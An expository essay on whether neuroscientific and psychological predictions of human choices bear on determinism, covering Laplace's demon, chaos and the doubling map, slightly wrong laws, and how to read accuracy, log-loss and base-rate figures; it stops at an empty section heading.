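# Predicting Human Decisions and the Question of Determinism

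## What it means to say that a choice is determined, and what a prediction is

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later, including human choices. The thesis is old, but for most of its history nobody had measurements of a choice being made. Neuroscientists now record brain activity in the seconds before a person reports deciding, and psychologists fit models to people's past behaviour. Both can predict some choices better than chance, and some scientists take this as evidence that choices are determined.

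Much of the argument has relied on one experiment. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked volunteers in a brain scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A statistical model trained on the scans could forecast the button several seconds before the volunteers reported deciding, but it was right only about 60 per cent of the time at best, where guessing gives 50. *Taking Aim at Free Will* (Smith, 2011), a feature in the journal *Nature*, quotes John-Dylan Haynes, the neuroscientist who led the work, as later having a "big vision about the whole deterministic universe". The writer Sam Harris drew a similar conclusion from brain research, writing that "your brain has already determined what you will do". *Defining free will away* (Nahmias, 2012) quotes this line in order to dispute it. Adina Roskies,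 a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave Smith the standard reply that such results may bear on whether actions are predictable but not on whether determinism is true.

Haynes's conclusion follows only if something in place before the press left just one button possible. A brain pattern that goes with the left button six times in ten does not do that. If a law of nature made the pattern go with the left button without exception, the choice would be locally determined, which is still a much narrower claim than determinism about the world. If the pattern only made the left button overwhelmingly likely, this would be virtual determinism. The field's vocabulary blurs these differences. Soon and colleagues put "determinants" in their title and ask which brain regions "predetermine conscious intentions", but people who talk of neural determinants usually do not commit themselves to determinism proper,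 as the philosopher Keil (2008) points out in *Determinism*, an encyclopedia entry for neuroscientists.

### The definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out the usual definition of determinism. Let S(t) be a complete description of the state of the world at time t, and let L be a complete statement of the laws of nature. Determinism is true if S(t) and L together entail S(t′) for any other time t′, meaning that S(t) and L could not both be true while S(t′) was false. In most deterministic physical theories, the entailment runs backwards in time as well as forwards, but debates about choice concern only the forward direction. Keil quotes a shorter version from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen: "there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future".

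The definition refers to the whole world because the state of a smaller part may not be enough to fix a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes Mary, who looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a while longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that decision, because the starlight had not yet arrived. If nothing travels faster than light, fixing what Mary does from a month away requires the state of everything within one light-month of her. Smaller sets of prior events also leave room for exceptions. The start of a football match may be enough to send Ted to the fridge for a beer, unless the phone rings with terrible news, an asteroid is about to hit the house, or Ted simply decides not to go. Nobody can list every exception, but the complete state of the world makes a list unnecessary because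 it already includes the phone call and the asteroid.

The laws must also be complete, which means that they have no exceptions, cover everything, and fix a single outcome rather than assign probabilities to several. A world is therefore not deterministic if some of its basic laws are probabilistic or if some things in it, such as nonphysical minds, fall under no law. The departure from determinism can be slight. Suppose that a particle popped into existence at random once every thousand years, somewhere in a region a thousand light years in radius, and that everything else followed strict laws. Determinism would be false in that world, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone worried about what determinism means for free action would have just as much reason to worry.

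### What determinism does not include

People often confuse determinism with fatalism. By fatalism, philosophers usually mean the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from how they in fact act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* traces the classic argument for it to Aristotle. If two people in 1900 disagree about whether there will be a sea battle on the first day of 2100, one of them is right. According to the argument, if it was already true in 1900 that the battle would happen, nobody could ever have prevented it. This reasoning doesn't rely on laws of nature. Most philosophers think it is a mistake to infer that the battle is unavoidable because the statement is true, since a statement about 2100 can be true because of what people freely do in 2100.

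Determinism also does not imply fatalism in the cruder, everyday sense, that things will turn out the same whatever anyone does. The philosopher Hilary Bok, in *The Implications of Advances in Neuroscience for Freedom of the Will*, imagines someone who reasons that it is already settled whether there will be coffee in the pot tomorrow, so there is no point in making any. But if there is coffee tomorrow, it will be because someone made it, and if the coffee is determined, so is someone's making it. The Stoic Chrysippus answered the ancient version, the "idle argument", in much the same way: precautions may save you, and if they do, you were fated to take them. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) concludes from this that even fatalists need not think effort useless, and that what distinguishes fatalism is that it makes no reference to causation.

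Determinism is also different from the claim that every event has a cause. Older writers equated the two, but few philosophers still do. A cause can make its effect more likely without guaranteeing it, as when exposure to a virus causes an illness that not everyone exposed will catch. If the basic laws turned out to be probabilistic, every event might still have a cause, but some events would have no cause that guaranteed them.

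Physicalism, the view that minds are wholly physical, is also independent of determinism. Nonphysical minds could obey deterministic laws, and a purely physical world could run on probabilistic ones. Keil observes that people who insist that the brain "works deterministically" often mean only that no soul intervenes in it and no miracles happen there. Someone who rejects determinism can accept both claims. A neuroscientific finding that a decision has a basis in the brain therefore does not settle whether anything fixed the decision in advance.

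Determinism also does not imply that conscious intentions do nothing. Benjamin Libet, whose experiments in the 1980s began this line of research, wrote that if physical laws wholly determined us we would be "essentially sophisticated automatons", with feelings and intentions that have no effect on what we do. Bok replies that this would follow only if choices and efforts were not themselves natural events. If they are, earlier events can determine them and they can still determine what we do. As Nahmias puts it, "causes can be caused". Conscious intentions could also lack effects in an indeterministic world. So if an experiment showed that the feeling of deciding comes too late to affect the action, that would not make determinism more or less likely.

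This leaves open whether a determined choice could be free. Compatibilists hold that it could, while incompatibilists hold that it could not. A compatibilist may have no opinion on whether determinism is true. In the older literature, incompatibilists are either libertarians or hard determinists. Libertarians (the name has nothing to do with the political view) believe that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Hard determinists believe that determinism is true, or near enough to true, and that we therefore lack free will. Bok is a compatibilist who holds that people are free when they can do what they choose and what to do really is up to them.

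### Laplace's intelligence and the link to prediction

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave determinism its most famous expression, and he described it in terms of prediction. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), he imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and has unlimited power to analyse these data. To this intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Laplace's model was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one comet and predicted its next return, and Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. Laplace thought the path of a single molecule of air was just as regular as an orbit, and that the only difference was our ignorance. He made no exception for people,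 writing that even "the freest will" cannot act without a motive that determines it.

The passage contains a claim about the world, that each state of the universe produces the next, and a claim about knowledge, that a sufficiently great mind could work out the future. Keil argues that Laplace merged the two claims and that they should be kept separate, because the claim about knowledge brings extra difficulties. For instance, such a mind would need to learn the present state of everything without disturbing it, but any ordinary measurement uses energy and so changes the thing measured. Karl Popper nonetheless defined determinism through predictability in *The Open Universe* (1982), and argued that this "scientific determinism", as he called it, is false. Keil accepts that refutation, but it does not refute the claim about the world, which is a good reason not to define determinism as Popper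 did. Most philosophers of science now separate determinism from predictability. Where the predictor is a human being or some other finite agent inside the world, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even calls the two "simply not logically connected at all", and chaos is one well-known reason.

A prediction is a statement about a specified outcome, made beforehand by a specified predictor from specified data. Claims that human choices are "predictable" often leave out one of these elements, which makes it hard to know what would count against them. In Laplace's story, the data are the complete state of the universe, the predictor has unlimited powers of calculation, and the outcome is everything. In the button experiment, the data are scans of a few brain regions, the predictor is a decoder (a statistical model trained to infer a choice from recorded brain activity), and the outcome is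 left or right. A friend who says you will order coffee also makes a prediction, using only memories of earlier breakfasts. A forecast that researchers compute after the session from recordings made before the choice is a prediction only in an extended sense, because it is not made beforehand.

None of these everyday or laboratory predictors comes close to meeting the requirements for certainty. Bok lists four: a science of the brain good enough to predict a particular choice, a complete description of the person's brain and body at some starting point, knowledge of everything that will affect the person between then and the choice, and enough computing power to combine all this. A decoder uses almost none of these. It finds a statistical association between a pattern of brain activity and a button press, which it can do whether or not the association results from a law.

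### Chance and ignorance

If a forecaster puts the probability of the left button at 60 per cent, that number could mean either of two different things. Laplace held that probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge. He illustrated this with three urns, A, B and C, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows only this should give a ball drawn from C a one-third probability of being black. They should raise it to one half if they learn that A holds white balls, and to certainty if they learn that B does too, even though the contents of C have not changed.

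An objective chance is a probability that would remain even for someone who knew everything there was to know beforehand. In the notation above, it is a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for an outcome given both S(t) and L. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, for example, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom does not settle when it will decay, only the probability that it will decay within a given time. If determinism is true, there are no chances of this kind, because the complete state and the laws give every outcome a probability of 0 or 1. (Some philosophers, who think of laws as summaries of the patterns in events, allow objective chances in a deterministic world, but they use a looser notion of chance.) The decoder's 60 per cent might reflect an objective chance in the brain, ignorance of everything the scanner missed, or both, and the figure alone is not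 enough to tell which.

### Whether physics is deterministic

Physics cannot at present settle whether choices are determined. If the world is deterministic, every choice is determined, whatever the scanner shows. But even Newton's mechanics, the theory that inspired Laplace, may not be fully deterministic. The philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. Other philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system.

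Quantum mechanics is the more serious case, and whether it is deterministic depends on how it is interpreted. Its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic and describes how the wavefunction (the mathematical description of a quantum state) changes over time. On the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement interrupts this process and the wavefunction "collapses" to one result at random. On the many-worlds interpretation, the wavefunction never collapses. Every result happens in its own branch of reality, and the whole develops deterministically, although an observer in one branch sees only one result. David Bohm's 1952 version gives every particle a definite position at all times and adds an equation that fixes its path, so quantum probabilities reflect ignorance of where the particles started. It makes the same predictions as the Copenhagen interpretation for non-relativistic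 quantum mechanics, but physicists have not yet extended it satisfactorily to the Standard Model of particle physics.

Specialists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (Scientific American, 2025) reprints a survey by *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers, in which 36 per cent favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 15 per cent many worlds, 7 per cent Bohm's theory and about 4 per cent theories in which the wavefunction collapses spontaneously. Only 24 per cent thought their favoured interpretation was correct. *Nature* sent the survey to more than 15,000 people, so those who answered may not be typical. But no poll could have settled the question, and the interpretations agree on nearly everything that anyone can measure.

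Agreement on one deterministic theory would not settle whether the world is deterministic. In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, the philosopher Charlotte Werndl distinguishes whether a model is deterministic from whether the real system is, and answering the first question does not automatically answer the second. Keil similarly argues that a deterministic theory shows the world is deterministic only if the theory leaves nothing out, and no existing theory is that complete. Proof of quantum chance would not make human choices random, either. Chance events among particles may average out well below the scale of a brain, so a person could be very nearly deterministic even if the world is not.

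## Predictable in principle and predictable in practice

People often link determinism to prediction with the phrase "in principle". Nobody can say now what a given person will order for lunch next March, but if the order is already determined, it seems predictable in principle. Whether it is depends on what we assume the predictor has, which might be perfect measurements, full knowledge of the laws of nature, unlimited computing power, unlimited time or a vantage point outside the world. Determinism does not supply any of these by itself.

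### What the words can grant

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) distinguish three powers of Laplace's all-knowing intelligence, now usually called his demon. The demon knows the exact state in which a system starts, knows the true law by which that state changes, and can calculate the state at any later time arbitrarily fast. A predictor with only two of these powers can still fail badly.

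If determinism is true, the world has an exact state at each moment, but that doesn't mean anyone could measure that state or even write it down, since a single position might need infinitely many digits. Robert Bishop's *Anvil or Onion?*, a paper on what Laplace's determinism consists of, includes the condition that a description can match any state with an error as small as one likes, though not zero. For some systems, the difference between an arbitrarily small error and none is large. It is doubtful whether zero error makes sense even as an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chaos* reject the common claim that, in classical physics, a measurer could "in principle" reduce the disturbance from measuring to zero or ignore it.

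The laws raise a similar problem. Determinism does not require that anybody could discover them, or that they are short enough to state.

Computing power is a less obvious idealisation. In *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon*, the computer scientist John Longley argues that whether perfect data and perfect laws are always enough to work out the future depends on what "work out" means. He imagines one demon that can survey every possible history and pick out the only one that obeys the laws, and a more modest demon that has to follow an algorithm. Longley thinks the modest demon can work out the future of a finite number of particles under ordinary differential equations in all cases of physical interest, apart from awkward ones such as three billiard balls colliding at exactly the same instant.

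Continuous fields are harder. The wave equation gives each suitable starting wave one future. But in 1981 the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards constructed a starting wave whose height an algorithm can compute everywhere, yet whose height at one place and one later time no algorithm can compute. Their construction requires a starting wave whose slope is not computable. The result also depends on how we measure the difference between two waves. The step from present to future is not computable if we use the largest difference in height, but it is if we use energy, because waves conserve energy. This example does not involve brains, but it shows that a future can be unique without being computable from a given kind of data.

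Time matters too, since a calculation that takes a year cannot predict what someone will do tomorrow. An embedded predictor also faces difficulties that Laplace's demon, which only observes, does not, because it is part of what it has to predict and its forecasts can alter what people do.

Determinism means only that a single future follows from the exact state and the exact laws. To conclude that the future is predictable, one must also assume a predictor that knows the exact state and laws, can derive their consequences in time, and does not interfere.

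### A determined process that soon becomes unpredictable

The doubling map, also called the Bernoulli map, takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops any whole-number part. Repeating this from 0.3 gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4, and so on. The rule involves no chance, so the same starting number always gives the same sequence. It is one of the simplest chaotic systems.

In binary notation, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal notation. Dropping the whole number then deletes the digit that has crossed the point. Suppose someone measures x to six binary digits and gets 0.101100. Here is what they know as the process runs:

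| Steps taken | What they know of x | Half of the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.101100… | upper |
| 1 | 0.01100… | lower |
| 2 | 0.1100… | upper |
| 3 | 0.100… | upper |
| 4 | 0.00… | lower |
| 5 | 0.0… | lower |
| 6 | 0.… | unknown |

Each step removes one known digit, so after six steps the measurement gives no information about where x is. A measurement accurate to 20 binary digits, which locates x to within about one part in a million, gives none after 20 steps. The later digits of the starting number existed from the start and determined everything that happened, but the measurement did not include them.

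The same reasoning gives a general estimate of how far ahead a forecast can go. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains, a small error in a chaotic system typically grows like the initial error multiplied by e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which nearby starting points separate. If a forecast is useful only while its error stays below some tolerance, it lasts until

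T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

In the doubling map the error doubles at every step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the initial error is 1/2^20 and the tolerance is 1, the length of the whole interval, the horizon is 20 steps. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/ln 2, or about 10 steps, however precise the measurement already was. A forecast 100 steps ahead would need a starting error of about 10^-30.

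A demon that can make its measurement error as small as it likes, but not zero, can forecast the state of the doubling map at any step, provided that it chooses the step before it measures. It could forecast every step from a single measurement only if that measurement had no error.

The formula is only a rule of thumb for most other systems. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, points out that a Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinite time. Over shorter periods, errors can grow at a different rate or even shrink, as they do in some regions of the Lorenz model, a set of chaotic equations for convection in fluids. The formula also can't be applied to human choices, because nobody has a law of motion for a brain from which to calculate λ.

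An observer may also see much less than six digits. Suppose that at each step someone learns only which half of the interval x is in, and writes 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. Their record consists of the binary digits of the starting number, in order. Any particular run of n digits corresponds to starting numbers in an interval of width 1/2^n. If the starting number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each run of n digits therefore has probability 1/2^n, which is exactly its probability if someone tosses a fair coin n times. (The spread of starting numbers matters here: x = 1/3 gives a record that alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.)

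Nolland (2025) uses this example in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* to show that a deterministic rule and a chance process can have the same observable content, and more general results of this kind exist. Someone could study the record for years and still get the next entry right only half the time, even though the starting number settles every entry in advance. Predictive accuracy no better than guessing is therefore compatible with complete determinism.

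### Old data that become irrelevant

Werndl argues against the view, common among writers on chaos, that chaos contributes to unpredictability through the rapid growth of small errors, because errors also grow rapidly in systems that nobody would call chaotic. If x doubles at each step and keeps its whole-number part, the error doubles too, but an estimate that starts within 1 per cent of the truth stays within 1 per cent because x grows at the same rate. Werndl also rejects the proposal that chaos is distinguished by large-scale order combined with small-scale disorder, since some chaotic systems lack this combination and some non-chaotic ones have it.

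Werndl herself proposes that to be chaotic is to be mixing. In a mixing system, any bundle of possible starting states spreads through the whole range of states, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. Suppose someone wants to predict an event B and has the information A that the system was in a certain region n steps earlier. As n grows, the probability of B given A approaches the probability of B alone. Werndl calls sufficiently past events "approximately probabilistically irrelevant" to the prediction.

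In the doubling map, suppose someone knows only the first 20 binary digits of x. The probability they should assign to x being in the upper half after 20 steps is exactly one half, the same as for someone who knows nothing about x. The original measurement no longer provides any evidence about which half x will be in at that point.

Werndl's claim has two limits that matter for choices. It covers only sufficiently old data, so a forecaster who keeps taking new measurements can still make good short-range forecasts of a chaotic system. It also assumes that the data narrow the starting state down only to a region of some size, as real measurements do. An exact starting state remains relevant forever, so the claim is consistent with chaotic systems being deterministic, as they are by definition.

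If brains were chaotic in this sense, a scan taken long enough before a decision would be useless for predicting it, though a scan taken just before might still be very useful. A decoder that did worse as the time between scan and decision grew would be consistent with chaos, but equally consistent with chance events that kept occurring during that time.

### A law that is slightly wrong

Frigg and colleagues argue that a slightly wrong law is a worse problem for a forecaster than imprecise data. They make the case with two apprentices to Laplace's demon, both of whom can calculate as well as the demon. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law but has imprecise data. The Freshman also has imprecise data, and his law is slightly wrong.

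The demon asks them to forecast the number of fish in a pond, week by week. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. The Freshman uses a standard model of population growth, in which next week's density is 4r(1 − r). The true law differs a little:

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two laws' values for the following week never differ by more than 0.005. Where they differ most, the Freshman's prediction is 0.50031 and the true value is 0.49531.

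Neither apprentice tries to name a single future density, because both know the pond is chaotic. They take 1,024 starting densities that fit the data, run each one forward, and get probabilities by counting how many end up in each of 32 equal ranges. The Senior Apprentice's probabilities spread out as her data become less informative about the pond's state, but they remain as good as her data allow. The Freshman's probabilities resemble hers at two and four weeks. By week eight the two forecasts barely overlap, so he considers what will happen very unlikely and things that won't happen very likely.

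A single unlucky start might have produced this result, so Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,048 starting conditions. After eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the Senior Apprentice's in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the first example. Giving the Freshman the exact starting density would not correct his probabilities, because the two laws soon turn the same density into quite different ones.

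Even small errors in his probabilities are expensive. The Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead, a range at which his forecasts still look nearly right, and uses those forecasts to set the odds. The gamblers know nothing that he doesn't. They follow fixed rules, such as always staking a tenth of their money on outcomes that he rates between 1/16 and 1/8. In simulations of 2,048 such casinos, each starting with £1 million, most went bust within a few rounds and none lasted beyond 40.

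The Senior Apprentice knows roughly how imprecise her data are and can spread her probabilities to match. The Freshman has no comparable way to allow for an error in the law, because he doesn't know what the error is. Her forecasts can therefore become uninformative, while his can be misleading, which Frigg and colleagues call "very different vices".

It is less certain how widely this applies. Some systems are structurally stable, meaning that a small change in the law changes their behaviour only a little, and the Freshman would forecast those well. Mathematicians have shown that many systems are not stable in this way, but Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that their general claim about probability forecasts is plausible but not proven. Even in the pond, the two forecasts look alike again at weeks 16 and 32, once both have spread out to the long-run pattern.

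For human choices, the argument applies mainly to Bok's requirement of a science of the brain good enough to predict a particular decision. If brains resemble the pond, a simulation built on nearly correct laws could give confident but wrong forecasts of what a person will do, even from a perfect scan. The argument applies less to decoders, because they do not run a law forward through many steps and researchers can check their forecasts directly against people's choices.

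### Prediction without determinism

Prediction can also succeed even if determinism is false. Suppose that each morning there is an objective chance of 99 per cent that a certain woman orders coffee and 1 per cent that she orders tea. A friend who predicts coffee every day will be right about 99 times in 100. Laplace's demon could not do better. Frigg and colleagues note that in a world with chances the demon would give perfect probabilities, so each morning it could say only that the chance of coffee is 99 per cent.

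The friend could easily have a perfect record. If the daily chance of coffee is 99 per cent, the probability of 100 coffees in a row is about 37 per cent. If the daily chance is 99.99 per cent, the probability of 1,000 in a row is about 90 per cent. More data can rule out larger chances of tea. For example, if the daily chance of tea were above 1 per cent, a run of 300 coffees would happen less than one time in 20. But no finite run can rule out every chance above zero, so such a record could support virtual determinism at most.

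Predictability also depends on what is being predicted. If each toss of a coin has an objective chance of one half of landing heads, nobody can predict a single toss better than by guessing. In a million tosses, however, the number of heads will almost certainly fall between 498,500 and 501,500. Forecasts of how many people in a large population will do something can be accurate for the same reason, so their accuracy tells us very little about whether each person's action was determined.

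### Why Bishop separates the two notions

In his encyclopedia entry on determinism, Bishop calls the core of the thesis unique evolution, meaning that a given state is always followed by the same history. He compares this to a film. Whenever someone starts *Jurassic Park* from a given frame, the same frames follow, whether or not anyone in the audience can guess them. Bishop concludes that predictability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a deterministic law.

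This fits the distinction between ontic and epistemic descriptions of a state. An ontic description gives the state as it is, independent of observation, and an epistemic description gives what observers can find out about it. In the doubling map, the number x is the ontic state and its first 20 digits are an epistemic one. Unique evolution holds for x but fails for the 20 digits, because numbers that share them soon diverge. The physicist Harald Atmanspacher (2001) makes the same distinction in his title, *Determinism Is Ontic, Determinability is Epistemic*.

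Bishop's other reason concerns the inference from a deterministic model to a deterministic system. This inference assumes that the states in the model correspond to the real states of the system, and that the possibilities in the model are the system's real possibilities. Bishop calls this the faithful model assumption. He thinks it is fairly harmless in many contexts, but not for nonlinear systems, in which a small change in conditions may have a large effect. For example, the Freshman's model of the pond is deterministic and almost correct, but it predicts the pond's behavior poorly.

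Successful prediction does not establish that a model is faithful. "She always orders coffee" is a deterministic model of the woman at breakfast, since it allows only one outcome, and it is right 99 per cent of the time. Her orders are still undetermined, and the model is deterministic only because it leaves out the chance that she orders tea. Real psychological models give even less support for inferring that people's decisions are determined. Bishop finds no theory in the behavioural sciences precise enough for anyone to ask whether it satisfies unique evolution.

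Bishop, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, points out a further limitation of observation. Suppose we define determinism by what actually happens, so that a system counts as deterministic if the same history follows whenever it returns to the same state. An atom that drifts in a line from the sun towards the North Star and occasionally swerves by chance would pass this test, but only because it is never in the same state twice. Determinism therefore has to be a claim about every history that could follow a given state, including those that never happen. A person's brain is presumably never in exactly the same state twice either, so even a complete record of someone's life would not show whether a different choice could have followed from the same state.

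### An ideal observer outside the world

Defenders of a link between determinism and prediction still have a good reply. They can imagine an observer outside the world who knows its exact state and complete laws and can see everything that follows from them. If determinism is true, this observer can deduce what each person will later do. Chaos is no obstacle because there is no initial error to grow, and the forecast cannot change what anyone does because nobody in the world receives it. Longley's wave shows only that such an observer may need powers beyond those of an algorithm.

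The reply is correct, and it gives "predictable in principle" a clear meaning. Bishop also accepts that determinism implies some predictability, though a much weaker kind than people have often supposed. But the observer has exactly the powers needed to know what is entailed, so saying that it could predict every choice adds almost nothing to saying that every choice is determined.

The reply can't be tested, since nobody can consult the observer. Real predictors can be tested, but their results don't settle whether determinism is true. A determinist can attribute a failed forecast to the measurements, the model or the computer, and the doubling map shows that this may be right. If a forecast succeeds, someone who believes in chance can answer that a 99 per cent chance could have produced the same success.

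In *Determinism and predictability*, the physicist N. G. Van Kampen (1991) concluded that Laplace's determinism is "neither verifiable nor falsifiable" and therefore has no real content. It is hard to dispute that determinism can't be verified or falsified, if verifying means proving. But concluding that it has no content also requires assuming that a claim nobody can test is empty, which many philosophers would reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that determinism alarms people because they think it means the distant past fixes their every move, and that this would be just as alarming if no demon could, or cared to, predict them.

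Experiments can still provide evidence of determinism, though not proof. If a system is deterministic and well isolated, starting it repeatedly in the same way should produce the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of coin tossing, where researchers found that precise control of the starting conditions produces the same result each time. This makes it more likely that coin tosses are ordinarily unpredictable because we don't know exactly how the coin left the hand. It doesn't rule out chance among the coin's particles, which might average out. The experiment is much harder to run with people, because someone who has made a choice remembers it and comes to the second trial with a changed brain. Van Kampen preferred to ask about predictability, which he regarded as a matter of degree. He thought it varies with the phenomenon and can be established only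 by examining the particular science.

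## How to read a prediction score

If predictability is a matter of degree, as Van Kampen thought, researchers have to measure it, and the usual measures are easy to misread. The same forecasts can look impressive or nearly worthless depending on which score researchers choose and what they compare it with.

### Accuracy and the guessing rate

Accuracy is the percentage of choices a forecast gets right. It means little without the guessing rate, the accuracy someone could reach without the data under test. For two equally frequent options, the guessing rate is 50 per cent. But if people press the left button 80 per cent of the time, anyone can reach 80 per cent by always guessing "left", so a brain decoder that scores 75 per cent does worse than guessing.

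Other simple information can further raise the score that a prediction from brain activity has to beat. If people tend to switch buttons, their last press helps predict the next one without a scanner. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses the term "floor" for how well a stated set of simple inputs already predicts the outcome. The paper is about reading information from the internal states of AI models, but the same reasoning applies to brains.

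Even above the guessing rate, accuracy can make a forecast sound more informative than it is. Information theory measures information in bits, and settling a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit. If a forecast is right with probability p, whichever option the person chooses, it conveys

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A decoder with 60 per cent accuracy supplies 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03, bits of information about the choice. At 80 per cent accuracy it supplies about 0.28 bits, and at 99 per cent about 0.92. So 60 per cent accuracy is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, but it supplies only about 3 per cent of the information needed to predict the choice with certainty.

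This formula applies when every forecast is equally reliable. Suppose instead that scans predicted one press in five with certainty and gave no information about the other four, and that researchers could tell which presses were which. Accuracy would again be 60 per cent (20 per cent from the certain predictions and 40 from lucky guesses), but the scans would convey 0.2 bits per press, about seven times as much as the formula gives. The difference between these cases matters to anyone asking whether brain activity ever fixes a choice, but accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

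### Log loss

Many psychological models give a probability for each option instead of naming one. Researchers often score them by log loss. For each choice, they take the probability p that the model gave to what the person did and compute −ln p, then average over all the choices. Lower scores are better. A choice adds 0 to the total if p was 1, 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 4.6 if p was 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Guessing between two options gives an average of 0.69.

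*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to test Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Raising e to the power of minus the loss makes the score easier to interpret. A loss of 0.43 becomes 0.65, which is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to what people did.

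A prediction score of 65 per cent doesn't mean the model was right 65 per cent of the time. The table compares the scores for two equally frequent options, assuming the forecaster is equally confident every time and its confidence matches its accuracy.

| Accuracy | Bits conveyed | Log loss | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
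| 85% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.95 |

A loss of 0.43 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 85 per cent if the model's confidence is the same for every choice. If its confidence is 100 per cent for some choices and 50 per cent for the rest, the same loss corresponds to an accuracy of only about 69 per cent.

Losses from different tasks are hard to compare. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, lists a loss of 0.70 for a game with four options. Guessing among four options gives a loss of 1.39, so the model did well, but 0.70 would be slightly worse than guessing if there were only two options. A loss near zero may not show any insight into psychology. In a go/no-go task, people have to press for one signal and hold back for another, and the language model had a loss of only 0.006 even before the extra training, presumably because most people followed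 the instructions.

### Signals that precede a choice without predicting it

Some of the best-known evidence about voluntary action concerns the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas. It appears when researchers average recordings made before many voluntary movements. A forecaster, however, has to predict the movement from the signal, and the probability that a movement follows the signal can be very different from the probability that the signal precedes a movement.

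Suppose researchers divide a long recording into 10,000 short windows, and a press follows 100 of them, a base rate of 1 per cent. Suppose also that a signal occurs in 95 of those 100 windows and in 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 windows. If the researchers predicted a press every time the signal occurred, they would make 590 predictions, and only 95 of them, about 16 per cent, would be right, even though the signal precedes nearly every press. For nine in ten predictions to be right, the signal would have to occur in only about 0.1 per cent of the windows that no press follows.

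These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever the event is rare, and the accuracy score doesn't show it. Someone who never predicted a press would be right for 99 per cent of the windows, compared with 95 per cent for someone who predicted a press whenever the signal occurred. The signal is still informative, since it raises the probability of a press from 1 to 16 per cent.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on the proportion of test windows that contain a press. If researchers picked equal numbers of windows with and without a press, 95 per cent of the alarms would be right. That figure would be correct for the test but would badly overstate how well the signal could predict presses in a continuous recording.

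### Whether, when and which

Soon and colleagues' decoder predicted which button a person would press, given that they pressed one. Predicting whether someone will press at all is a different task. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed people pictures that disappeared either when they pressed a key or automatically after a similar delay, then tested how early they could tell the two cases apart from brain activity. One reviewer objected that only one case involves a movement, so the test may not isolate the intention to move.

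Predicting when someone will press is another task, and the score depends on how much error the researchers allow. Suppose someone presses at random moments, on average once every ten seconds. Without brain data, a forecast that they will press within the next 20 seconds is right about 86 per cent of the time, while a forecast of a press within the next second is right about 10 per cent of the time. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others, because the choice of hand could be settled well before the timing, or the reverse.

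As with the million coin tosses, a forecast can be accurate about a group but not about its members. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer a sure payment to a particular gamble. A model that predicts 70 per cent is right about the group. But without other information about the individuals, it can do no better than predict the sure payment for everyone with a probability of 70 per cent, which gives 70 per cent accuracy and a log loss of 0.61.

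Brain recordings show a similar gap. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) forecast the firing of mouse neurons a twentieth of a second ahead. Forecasts of the neurons' total activity had a correlation of about 0.76 with the actual activity, where 1 would be perfect. For single neurons, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.18, depending on the brain region.

An average can also hide exceptions. Libet found that, on average, the readiness potential began before people reported an intention to move. *Lost in time* (2015), a replication, found that under one way of dating the start of the potential, one participant's potential began after the reported intention. It concludes that averages cannot support claims about whether the potential causes the intention.

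### Unseen data, unseen people and unseen tasks

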